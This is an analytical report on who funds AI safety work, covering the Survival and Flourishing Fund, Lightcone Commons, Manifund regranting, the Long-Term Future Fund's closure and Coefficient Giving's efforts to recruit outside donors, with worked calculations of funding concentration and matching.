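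Moskovitz's largest grant on the list is $3 million for Lightcone, although he had earlier wanted to distance himself from the rationalist community. He is also giving $785,000 to the Republican-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and $480,000 to PauseAI Global. So SFF's process has directed his money to groups that his foundation's adviser either could not recommend to it in 2024 or might not have chosen.

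SFF could become more valuable as a second judgement because its recommenders now influence money from the field's largest donor, but it is also becoming less financially independent. If Moskovitz withdrew, the main round would lose almost half its funding, and the groups he had already stopped funding once would again be at risk.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone returned to the idea of a shared platform in 2026 with Lightcone Commons. It uses the S-process and is open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is one of the platform's evaluators. Donors can follow any of the evaluators, bring in their own or fund organisations directly. Mowshowitz reported that the organisers expected to distribute about $20 million in the first round. By November, the forecast in Manifund's bulletin was $45 million.

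When two donors on a platform both like an applicant, each has a reason to wait for the other to pay and spend the savings elsewhere. *Lightcone Commons* explains that the platform addresses this by making them split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If a donor with $5 million and another with $1 million both want to fund a $300,000 project, they pay $250,000 and $50,000. A donor can avoid its share only by misstating what it values and risking that the project gets nothing.

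Evaluators receive 2% of the money directed through them, and the platform charges another 3%, with lower fees for large donors. An evaluator who guides $1 million in donations therefore earns up to $20,000. This pays people for work that both critics and admirers of SFF agree is slow, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting donors. An evaluator with unusual views could earn very little unless a rich donor happens to share them, in which case that one donor could be enough to provide a good income.

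The platform separates the donor's judgement from the evaluator's more than SFF did when Tallinn was its only large funder. Its independence will depend on whether new donors bring their own evaluators, because they could still end up following familiar people. Mowshowitz had already taken part in SFF four times, and Moskovitz was expected to be a substantial donor to the first round.

### How independent are the recommenders?

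In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz explains that SFF's recommenders assess how worthwhile each donation would be according to Tallinn's charitable goals, not simply their own values. SFF and its funders choose candidates for the panel together. Tallinn then decides how much to defer to each person, and in 2025 he deferred to some much more than others.

| Track in 2025 | Recommenders | Money directed | Average per recommender |
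|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |

On average, a Freedom Track recommender directed almost eight times as much money as one on the Fairness Track. Tallinn may have trusted the Fairness recommenders less, or they may have found fewer applicants worth funding. Either way, the Fairness Track, which was the closest to mainstream concerns about inequality, directed the least money, 5% of the total.

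Many of the people involved also know or support the organisations that apply. Two of the Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, though their track contributed very little to MIRI's recommendation, 97% of which came from Freedom Track recommenders. Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track a year after SFF's Initiative Committee gave him an unconditional gift of $200,000. The blogger Scott Alexander, who gave Lightcone $100,000 in 2023, announced that he would help evaluate SFF's grants in 2026. SFF's recusals deal with the most direct conflicts and have often removed half the panel from decisions about Lightcone, but they don't remove the remaining recommenders' ties through shared friends, conferences and websites.

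Belonging to one community does not make people agree, however. Writing about his first round in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Mowshowitz described "very deep, very central disagreements" with effective altruism and worried that it was becoming biased towards insiders. The 2025 results also suggest real differences within the panel. The Freedom Track recommended just over $1 million for PIBBSS, a research training programme, and the Main Track only $12,000. SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA, got $1.42 million from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track. (These gaps exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since a recommender may hold back when someone else has already covered an applicant's needs.)

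The recommenders seem fairly independent of Good Ventures when they choose among groups the community already takes seriously. They funded Lightcone and right-of-centre policy work when Good Ventures would not, and the S-process lets one enthusiast fund a group that most recommenders doubt. They offer less protection against mistakes that most of the community shares, for example if it overrates a research programme or if no speculator notices an outsider. SFF plans to recruit specialists for its climate and animal welfare rounds, who may bring different judgement, but only to causes outside AI safety.

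Tallinn also has other connections of his own. He was on the board of the Center for AI Safety in 2023, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). Between 2023 and 2026 he gave or pledged about $8 million to the centre and its advocacy arm through SFF. The Frontier Model Forum reports that he also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

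Tallinn and Moskovitz also both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led in 2021. Critics have argued that investing in an AI company can make it socially harder to speak out against that company later. Tallinn's support for PauseAI suggests that his stake has not stopped him from funding people who oppose what Anthropic does. Even so, a group that wanted to criticise Anthropic would find that both of the field's longest-standing large donors had invested in it.

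## Do regrantors and small funds spread the decisions?

Coefficient rarely makes very small grants. The 232 grants it lists for 2025 under its AI and catastrophic-risk funds averaged about $1.8 million, while SFF's 2025 grants averaged $390,000. Someone who needs $10,000 by next month can try one of SFF's speculators or one of the small funds that have opened since 2023.

Besides Lightspeed Grants, the new grantmakers in 2023 included Manifund's regranting programme, an AI safety fund at the Foresight Institute (a nonprofit that supports ambitious technology research), and Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors. Together, the four committed $8.5–9.7 million that year, enough to replace only a few percent of the yearly funding lost when FTX collapsed. More than half of that money came from Lightspeed, which got most of its funding from Tallinn.

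The argument for regranting is that researchers know things about each other that a foundation's staff can't easily find out. Someone who supervised a student last year has a good idea whether that student can run a project, and if they have $50,000 to give away, they can fund the student in days, without a committee. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* adds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker's contacts and expertise are limited.

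### Manifund's donors and regrantors

Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, started Manifund in 2023. That May he met an anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D", who liked the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme and wanted to fund a smaller one. D offered $1.5 million and chose five well-known regrantors, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund added eleven more with about $50,000 each, mostly from an SFF grant. According to Manifund's review of 2023, the two pools were $1.4 million and $400,000.

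Sixteen people could now choose grants, but nearly all the money came from D and SFF. D supplied 78% of the budget and SFF about 22%, so the concentration index for sources is 0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66. If the regrantors in each pool had equal budgets, D's five controlled 15.6% of the total each and the other eleven 2% each, so the index for decisions is 5 × 0.156² + 11 × 0.02² = 0.13.

| | Concentration index | Effective number |
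|---|---|---|
| Sources of money | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| People choosing grants | 0.13 | 8 |

If D had left, 78% of the budget would have gone too, however well the regrantors had chosen.

D's regrantors had excellent credentials but little time. They supported 15 grants, while the smaller regrantors supported 41. Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to make an active search worthwhile for people in such demand. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was an exception and made nine grants. Much of D's money was still unspent in December, when three regrantors recommended so many grants that Manifund ran out of budget and had to reject two it would normally have approved. Manifund thought the regrantors could probably have found better projects, or funded the same ones sooner, if they had not waited.

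For its own pool, Manifund took chances on people with little or no record as grantmakers, some of whom applied for the role. It now looks for good taste, spare time and a supply of promising projects ("dealflow"). Some of the regrantors it chose for 2025 had received Manifund grants themselves, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

Applicants post proposals on Manifund's website, where anyone can read and discuss them. A regrantor who wants to fund a proposal publishes their reasons. Regrantors can also approach people who have not applied. Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission before releasing the money. Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between a regrantor and a recipient.

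Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in 2023, $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. These totals include gifts that other donors make through the site. Regrantors had given $5.1 million by July 2026, in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. This public list names each regrantor but not the donors who funded their budgets.

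Manifund hoped that good regrants would attract more donors to the programme. In 2023 about forty individuals gave $95,000 through its open call for proposals, but they mostly picked projects themselves and put very little into regrantors' budgets. That September Manifund had a waiting list of qualified regrantors and about one strong new application a week, according to a funding application quoted in *Measure is unceasing* (2023). Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants both turned down its requests for funding. For 2026 it wants at least $2 million, and it is asking regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, which would add new sources of money as well as new decision-makers.

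### From a $143,200 grant to a $160 million one

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues proposed a new line of research called "developmental interpretability". They wanted to study the abrupt changes that neural networks go through during training, and use them to explain the structures that form inside the networks. They asked for money to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing.

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a research training programme, and gave $100,000. Three other regrantors brought the total to $143,200. At least two of them relied on Hubinger's endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, so the four regrantors did not all decide independently.

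Hoogland said this was the team's first research funding and that it let them start months earlier. He was also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support helped them raise money later, including $500,000 from SFF. The team became a nonprofit called Timaeus, published many papers and eventually merged with Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million in 2026.

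Manifund estimates that its $143,200 in grants to Timaeus would be worth $7.6 million, or 53 times as much, if they had bought shares. That is more than the $5.2 million budget of the entire regranting programme since 2023. The estimate treats a large grant as a result, but that grant is money for work that Resolution has yet to do.

The calculation also assumes that Timaeus would not have succeeded without Manifund. Jesse Richardson, a Manifund employee, took a more cautious view. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, called it "probable" that the team would have found its later funding anyway. If c is the chance that it would not have, the credit due to Manifund is:

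c × $7.6 million

The credit exceeds $5.2 million only if c is above 68%, and Richardson's judgement implies it is below 50%. The grant still looks good at much lower values. If c is 10%, the credit is $760,000, about five times what the regrantors gave, not counting any benefit from the earlier start.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was making small grants long before Manifund existed. It started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the part of CEA that ran it. Its managers chose grants part-time and spent most of their time doing the kinds of work the fund supported. The money came from public donations and Open Philanthropy.

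Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) while working at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the two organisations began to separate. Bergal stepped down as chair, and Open Philanthropy replaced its direct funding with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, until early 2024. The offer rewarded LTFF for finding new donors but left it short of money until it found them. In September Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, estimated that LTFF would be short by $450,000 a month for the next six months, or $2.7 million in total.

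LTFF gave away around $5–6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026. They still had $3.7 million, enough for three years at the 2025 rate, so lack of money does not explain the closure. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing leader wrote that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, had also caused legal difficulties for CEA, the organisation that housed the fund. The leader had begun to avoid proposals that would be awkward for CEA to handle. So although LTFF had become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, its choices still depended on CEA.

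About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million is paying for the first grants of the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as a replacement with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The new fund plans to make grants typically below $150,000 and needs to raise much more than its starting money. By 1 November it had not published any grants.

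### AISTOF and BlueDot

At the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), many donors rely on one grantmaker. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has the equivalent of about one full-time employee and has made more than 150 grants. Manifund's bulletin does not name AISTOF's donors. Manifund's Trace database estimates that the fund has given $47 million but lists individual grants for only 9% of this, so outsiders can examine few of Zhang's choices.

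Some of the best evidence for AISTOF's value comes from Coefficient Giving, which had little to gain by admitting that a much smaller fund had moved first. In 2025, Coefficient said it had been slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was glad AISTOF had independently funded some of this work while Coefficient caught up. This doesn't show that Zhang's individual grants were good.

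BlueDot Impact distributes donors' money to far more recipients. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. Its "rapid grants" go up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. People who want to move into AI safety full-time can get up to $200,000, with an average wait of 12 days.

Coefficient is BlueDot's largest known donor. In September 2026, BlueDot took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Applicants now need to persuade BlueDot's staff instead of Coefficient's, but at least some of the money still comes from Coefficient. It is unclear how much of the $9.15 million was originally Coefficient's.

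### What does a small grant cost to make?

The next table compares average grant sizes.

| Grants | Total | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISTOF through Manifund, January–October 2026 | $2.77 million | 28 | $99,000 |
| BlueDot career grants, to November 2026 | $5.65 million | 95 | $59,000 |
| LTFF, 2017–2026 | $35 million | 820 | $43,000 |
| Manifund regrants, 2023 to July 2026 | $5.1 million | 331 | $15,000 |
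| BlueDot rapid grants, to November 2026 | $3.50 million | 1,181 | $3,000 |

Suppose investigating a proposal costs $1,500 in staff time. That is less than 0.1% of an average Coefficient grant, but 10% of an average regrant and half of a BlueDot rapid grant. A small funder has to spend much less time on each decision, or rely on people who already know the applicant.

Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% towards its costs, which is about $770 for an average regrant. That figure excludes the regrantors' time, which they gave for free in the 2023 programme. The FTX Future Fund paid its regrantors, but Chen suspected that its system created bad incentives.

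### Do small funds find what large ones miss?

Manifund, AISTOF, LTFF and BlueDot together gave about 4% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. Their expected share for 2026, including LTFF's successor, is 3%. They therefore lower the field's concentration index very little, and the best argument that they matter is that they find projects which larger donors later support. Timaeus is one example, and Manifund cites several others.

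| Project | Manifund money | Other funding |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Long later founded Eleos AI, which raised over $2 million from Macroscopic, Longview and others |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | About $38,000 | Later support from Macroscopic and Coefficient, among others |
| Neuronpedia, a tool for studying the insides of AI models | $2,500 | Later support from LTFF, AISTOF and SFF |
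| A 2024 survey of AI safety research | $9,000 from regrantors | $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF came first |

The survey is the clearest case of a small grant leading to a larger donor, because an Open Philanthropy employee found the proposal through Manifund's post on the EA Forum. Long's case is also persuasive, because he was unsure whether to ask for help until the regrantor Joel Becker offered to pay for five weeks of his time. With the others, it is harder to tell whether Manifund helped them attract funding or simply noticed them first.

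Becker's own account, *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, gives some reason for doubt. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He was the first donor to nearly all eight, and most later received significant funding from others. He also passed over some projects he liked because he thought other grantmakers could judge them better, and all of these found funding too. He still became more confident in regrantors' skill, but he worried that each regrantor would soon run out of good ideas as budgets grew.

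Judging small funds by whether large donors later support the same projects is also biased against good projects that Coefficient continues to overlook. Such projects look like failures, although finding them is a major reason to have separate decision-makers. Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding, received $135,000 from four regrantors in 2025 and early 2026. The regrantors disagreed with the largest donor but could provide only about 7% of the $2 million that Lightcone wanted for 2026.

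The regrantors also backed the same projects fairly often. In the programme's latest year, at least $1.1 million of the $2.0 million went to projects that two or more of them supported. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, or 18% of the total. The regrantors may have agreed partly because the projects were good and partly because they followed each other, as they did with Timaeus.

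A new source of money does not necessarily bring new decision-makers. Anton Makiievskyi gave $1 million in 2026 to launch grantmaking.ai, a platform housed under Manifund. The first three reviewers he and his colleagues recruited were all Manifund regrantors, according to *Find funding fast*. Makiievskyi seems to be the "Anton M" who was one of Manifund's ten largest individual donors in 2023, with $11,530. If so, he is a rare example of a large donor whom a small platform helped to develop.

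### Evaluations of regranting

Most published assessments come from people who ran or paid for the programmes. Halfway through the 2023 programme, D thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund also considered their quality high, but acknowledged that its staff were poorly placed to judge the regrantors' decisions because it had hired regrantors for knowing more than its staff did.

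In its 2026 appeal, Manifund presents six successes, which it chose with the help of an AI model that ranked past regrants. It argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because most of the benefit comes from a few outstanding grants. They would prove it if their benefits clearly exceeded the whole programme's cost and would not have happened without Manifund's money. Manifund gives the cost but does not estimate how the projects would have fared without that money.

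The charity adviser Giving What We Can evaluated LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the adviser could not apply this judgement to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different purpose. Giving What We Can had hoped to complete several evaluations of grantmakers in this area in 2026 but did not.

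Researchers could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed out. In grantmaking.ai's first round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the platform funded only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. If most of them went ahead anyway, the platform's grants probably made less difference than its grantees' successes suggest.

### Conflicts of interest

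The personal knowledge that makes regranting useful also creates conflicts of interest. Hubinger could judge Hoogland's ability because he had mentored him. Adam Gleave, another of D's regrantors, gave $10,500 to someone he had mentored and still worked with. Hubinger and his Anthropic colleague Tristan Hume both supported MATS, with Hume directing $150,000 to it, and some MATS graduates go on to work at Anthropic.

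In 2023 a commenter objected that Chen had given his wife a $50,000 regranting budget although she had little relevant experience. Chen replied that she worked on the website and that both of them needed to make grants to understand what regrantors wanted from it. He invited critics to judge her grants on their merits, since the grants and her reasons were public.

Publishing the reasons for a grant helps outsiders notice a conflict of interest, but it doesn't stop the grant. Becker was more cautious with a $41,700 biosecurity project. He had a connection to the recipient, so he recommended the project to another regrantor and contributed nothing himself.

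The decision to spend LTFF's remaining money through Lightcone Commons raised a similar issue, since Habryka runs the platform and was one of LTFF's managers. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, worth about $100,000 on LTFF's $2 million contribution. Habryka, Lundin and Caleb Parikh, who used to lead LTFF, are all evaluators on the platform. Parikh also advises Lundin's new fund. An applicant whom LTFF turned down may therefore meet some of the same people at both Lightcone Commons and Lundin's fund, which took over LTFF's work.

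## How have large new donors been brought in?

Small funds handled only about 4% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025, so substantially changing who pays for AI safety requires donors who can give millions of dollars a year. Open Philanthropy began looking for such donors in earnest in 2024. It had always hoped to advise others besides the couple behind Good Ventures, but it spent its first decade building enough staff to handle their money. According to Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures was approaching its target rate of giving by 2024, which left Open Philanthropy free to turn to other donors. Good Ventures' exits that year gave it another reason to find them quickly.

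### From one donor to many

The first big success was a fund to fight lead poisoning, not AI risk. A donor who had previously worked with Open Philanthropy independently decided to take on lead poisoning and suggested a pooled fund, in which several donors give money to one manager. The resulting Lead Exposure Action Fund raised over $125 million from twelve partners, according to Open Philanthropy's announcement of its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025). Pooling suited donors who did not want to build a foundation. One of the lead fund's backers, Anna McKelvey, gives with her husband, the Square co-founder Jim McKelvey. She said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) that giving through joint funds meant "we don't have to compete for that talent".

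Open Philanthropy hired a director of partnerships in December 2024, and its partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025. In early 2025 it typically gave its free advice to people who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year, but by October it was inviting anyone who planned to give $250,000. In November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes, including the one for AI, into funds that outside donors could join.

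A donor can now work with Coefficient in several ways, which differ in who makes the decisions.

| What the donor does | Who chooses the grants | Does the grantee gain a separate funder? |
|---|---|---|
| Joins one of Coefficient's funds | Coefficient's staff | No |
| Picks from a list of possible grants | The donor, from what Coefficient's staff found | Yes |
| Asks for help choosing a cause | The donor, often with further advice | Yes |
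| Joins another adviser's fund on Coefficient's suggestion | The other adviser's staff | Yes |

In AI, Coefficient Giving has mostly helped donors make their own grants. In its October 2025 appeal for AI safety funders, it said that many grantees, especially policy groups, benefit from having several distinct funders. A pooled fund saves time because the grantee applies once and the donor needs no staff, but it still gives the grantee only one funder. Coefficient also opened a pooled AI fund six weeks after the appeal. Its published totals for outside money do not separate contributions to the fund from grants that donors made themselves.

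Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for over $100 million in 2024, about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed, and over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth. Good Ventures' giving rose by about twice as much, roughly $230 million. It supplied about $570 million in 2024, if $100 million was 15% of that year's total, and about $800 million of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Coefficient therefore relied on Good Ventures for a smaller share of its funding but would lose more money if Good Ventures left.

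### How much of the outside money was for AI?

Coefficient's totals cover all its causes. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, by November 2025 outside donors had given it more than $300 million over two years, "mostly toward global health causes". If "mostly" means more than half, at most about $150 million was left for AI, biosecurity, farm animals, economic growth and its other causes.

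The 2024 figures suggest a smaller amount. The lead fund had raised $104 million by early 2025, and Habryka guessed that Good Ventures gave about a fifth of it, which would leave about $83 million from other donors. If Open Philanthropy counted all of this in its 2024 total of just over $100 million, only about $20 million remained for every other cause. Yet Muehlhauser wrote late that year that Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Both can be true if he meant the low end of "tens of millions", or if Open Philanthropy counted only part of the lead fund's four-year budget in 2024. So the best guess for AI is probably tens of millions of dollars a year, and it could be less.

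The field probably depends more on Good Ventures than the all-cause figures suggest. If other donors funded one-fifth of Coefficient's AI grants, the same share as across all causes, Good Ventures supplied 58% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. But Open Philanthropy noted in early 2025 that its grants database generally left out money from other donors. If that was still true of the $409 million in listed grants, nearly all of it came from Good Ventures, which would then have supplied about 72% of the table's total. Including, say, $50 million in unlisted grants from donors Coefficient advises would lower that share to 66%.

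The growth in the number of donors is less clear than the growth in money. In 2024 Muehlhauser counted more than 20 philanthropists who regularly took advice on catastrophic risks. In October 2025 Coefficient was advising "over 20" who gave significant amounts to AI safety. The second count is narrower, so the number may have grown between the two, and by 2026 Muehlhauser was referring to dozens of donors.

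### The matching argument

Coefficient tells new donors that their money can bring in more from Good Ventures. The reason is that many grantees limit how much of their budget can come from one source. Suppose a group's limit is a share c, outside donors give X, and Good Ventures gives S. The limit means that S can be no more than c × (S + X), which rearranges to:

S ≤ X × c / (1 − c)

Each extra dollar from outside therefore lets Good Ventures add up to c/(1 − c) dollars.

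| Most the group will take from one source | Good Ventures can add, per outside dollar | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| 50% | $1 | $2 |
| 67% | $2 | $3 |
| 80% | $4 | $5 |

In its appeal, Coefficient mentions only the one-for-one case, which corresponds to a limit of 50%. A looser limit produces a bigger match but is less likely to restrict a group's funding. A group with a $1 million budget that will take up to 80% from Good Ventures needs only $200,000 from everyone else, which it can probably raise without a new donor.

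The match works only while the limit is what stops Good Ventures from giving more. Suppose a group wants to spend $2 million, accepts no more than half from one source and has raised $600,000 from outside donors. Good Ventures can then give $600,000. If a new donor gives $100,000, Good Ventures can add $100,000, and this can continue until each side has given $1 million and the budget is covered. But if Good Ventures thought the group deserved only $500,000 from it, the new donation would not lead it to give more. Good Ventures might even give less because the group needed it less.

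Even when the match works, the extra money has to come from somewhere. If Good Ventures has a fixed budget for AI safety, a dollar it adds to this group is a dollar it doesn't give to another. The gain is then the difference in value between the two grants. Let v be the value of a dollar to the matched group, b the value of a dollar in the grant that Good Ventures would otherwise have made, and m the match from the table. The outside donor's dollar is worth:

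v + m × (v − b)

Suppose the group does 20% more good per dollar than Good Ventures' alternative, so b is 1 and v is 1.2. With a 50% limit, the outside dollar is worth 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. With an 80% limit, it is worth 1.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0. A donor who claimed credit for the whole match would get 2.4 and 6.0 instead. If the two grants are equally good, the match adds nothing, because it only moves Good Ventures' money from one grantee to another.

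The gain is larger if Good Ventures would otherwise have left the money unspent for some time, which is a realistic possibility. In early 2025 Berger called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks, and he thought the answer depended heavily on finding grants that could absorb the money. By lifting a grantee's limit, an outside donor could let Good Ventures make a good grant years earlier. But the couple intend to give the money away eventually, so the gain should be measured against a later grant rather than no grant.

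Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. A donor considering one would want to know whether the grantee would get Good Ventures' money anyway. For the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, the matching money does seem to have depended on other donations, since the fund ran short while it looked for other donors.

A grantee's limit on one funder's share of its budget may also protect its independence less than it appears to. If the outside money comes from donors who chose the group from Coefficient's list, Coefficient's staff still recommended all of its funding. A limit on the share recommended by any one adviser would prevent this, but the group would then have to find donors whom Coefficient does not advise.

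### Can outside donors do two to five times as much good?

Coefficient made a stronger claim in its October 2025 appeal, saying it could typically offer outside donors grant recommendations that were "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". It gave four reasons: Good Ventures would not fund some excellent projects, many groups needed more varied funders, new donors could correct Coefficient's blind spots, and the whole field was short of money.

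Only two of these reasons can explain why Coefficient's own recommendations would be so much better for outsiders. A general shortage of money doesn't give outsiders an advantage, because it makes everyone's next dollar more valuable, including Good Ventures'. Blind spots may well be important, but Coefficient's staff can't recommend projects they have overlooked, so a donor who wants to fill those gaps needs information from someone else.

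That leaves the groups Good Ventures won't fund and the groups that limit its share of their funding. A donation rarely has both advantages, because giving to a group that Good Ventures has ruled out doesn't allow Good Ventures to give more. For the excluded groups, the best available comparison is Todd's estimate from SFF's 2024 round that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as eligible groups did. This supports the lower half of Coefficient's range but not the top.

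By the formula, if a group's limit is 50% and Good Ventures' budget is fixed, an outside dollar is twice as good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar only if the group is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant. For the outside dollar to be five times as good, the group would have to be three times as good. With an 80% limit, these thresholds fall to 1.2 and 1.8 times. A few groups could plausibly meet them. Coefficient's appeal did not include a calculation, so readers cannot tell whether Coefficient had such groups in mind or counted the matched money at full value.

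The comparison also uses Good Ventures' marginal grants, the last ones it considers worth making, rather than its average grants. In his letter about 2025, Berger wrote that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above the funding bar. An outside donor's dollar could therefore do twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar and still do less than its average dollar.

Coefficient has an interest in the answer. It wrote the appeal to recruit donors, and its staff estimated the value of both the grants they offered and the grants they compared them with. It charges no fees, but more donors bring it more influence and help the grantees it already supports. On the other hand, Coefficient would not have published the claim if it only wanted to please Good Ventures, its main client, because the claim implies that Good Ventures' last dollar does at most half as much good as someone else's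 could.

The advantage may also have shrunk since the appeal. Good Ventures had loosened its restrictions on right-of-centre policy work only the day before the appeal, which still used conservative groups as its example of what Good Ventures might not fund. Money from other funders was also growing fast. In the November edition of Manifund's table, funders other than Coefficient give about $850 million in 2026, up from $157 million in 2025. Even the lower figures in the first edition add up to about $780 million for 2026. Scott Alexander told readers of his blog in *Open Thread 451* (September 2026) that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered. He thought small donors were still needed by some partisan organisations and especially by political candidates, who can't take certain kinds of institutional money. He made the remark in passing, but it suggests that foundations cannot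 fill some of the best remaining gaps.

Something similar happened in global health after Coefficient allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Coefficient acknowledged that GiveWell's next dollar would do less good than before and, according to the EA Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, that donors who moved their money elsewhere would be partly justified. If Good Ventures expands its AI giving as fast as planned, outside donors to the same groups may also find that their money does less good.

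### Donors who went elsewhere

Longview Philanthropy is the largest alternative adviser. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018 to design giving strategies for major donors. It moves most of its money through recommendations to those donors, but it also runs its own funds, including one for work on digital minds, an area Good Ventures declined to enter in 2024. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The running total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. One or a few very large gifts probably account for much of that rise, since a steady increase in clients would be hard-pressed to explain it.

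Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, makes its own grants, concentrating on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. In autumn 2026, it and Astralis, a pooled fund, offered around $10 million for work on how "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, can make AI safer. According to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applicants will get a final decision within eight weeks. So the two funders are backing their own agenda as well as adding money to familiar projects.

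Schmidt Sciences has mainly funded academics. Its $10 million AI safety programme supported 27 projects in 2025, at an average of $370,000 each. This is small compared with what Eric and Wendy Schmidt could afford, and their wider AI giving focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on speeding up progress in its capabilities. Still, the programme gives university researchers a funder that chooses grants independently of Coefficient.

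Jed McCaleb used to give through SFF and now has his own foundation, the Navigation Fund. Its support for Rethink Priorities' insect research shows that a donor of this size can replace Good Ventures in a small field, but that support does not add to the AI safety total. Manifund's table leaves out the Navigation Fund, so any AI grants the fund makes would be in addition to the table's figures.

AI companies and philanthropists pooled money in the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The donors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Together, the eight had provided about 2% of what Coefficient listed for 2025 alone. One round drew more than 100 proposals and funded 11, with an average of over $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association. The recipients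 included well-known AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and Apollo Research, as well as institutions less familiar in the field, such as the California Institute of Technology and Morgan State University. The nonprofit that managed the fund, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over and plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined research.

Government programmes can be larger. Britain's Alignment Project has over £27 million (roughly $36 million), about as much as SFF recommended in 2025. A government institute runs it, so its decisions do not depend on one philanthropist's confidence in an adviser. But companies and philanthropists have provided some of the money, and a research programme can't replace a donor for groups that campaign or lobby. America's AI Forge awards are for universities, so neither programme would do much for an independent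 policy group that lost its Coefficient grant.

### Are many donors with two advisers diverse?

Coefficient and Longview together moved about 83% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. Their projected share for 2026 is 65% based on the table's November figures. It was 76% based on the bulletin's first edition, which had higher projections for Longview and lower ones for several smaller funders. If most new donors ask one of these two advisers where to give, the number of people paying for AI safety could grow much faster than the number looking for good projects.

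The advisers say that donors make their own decisions. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that the other funders Open Philanthropy advised were independent and declined most of its recommendations. He added that each had its own preferences and that Good Ventures was one of the most flexible. Tuna has said that most of Coefficient's funding partners do not belong to the effective altruism community, although that includes donors to all its causes, not only AI.

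However, being able to refuse an adviser's suggestions does not help donors find projects that the adviser missed. Suppose an adviser overlooks 30% of good projects and shows the rest to twenty donors, who each independently fund one in five. A project on the list has a 99% chance of being funded by at least one donor, while an overlooked project has no chance. The overall chance for a good project is therefore 0.7 × 0.99, or 69%. Doubling the number of donors would raise it to no more than 70%.

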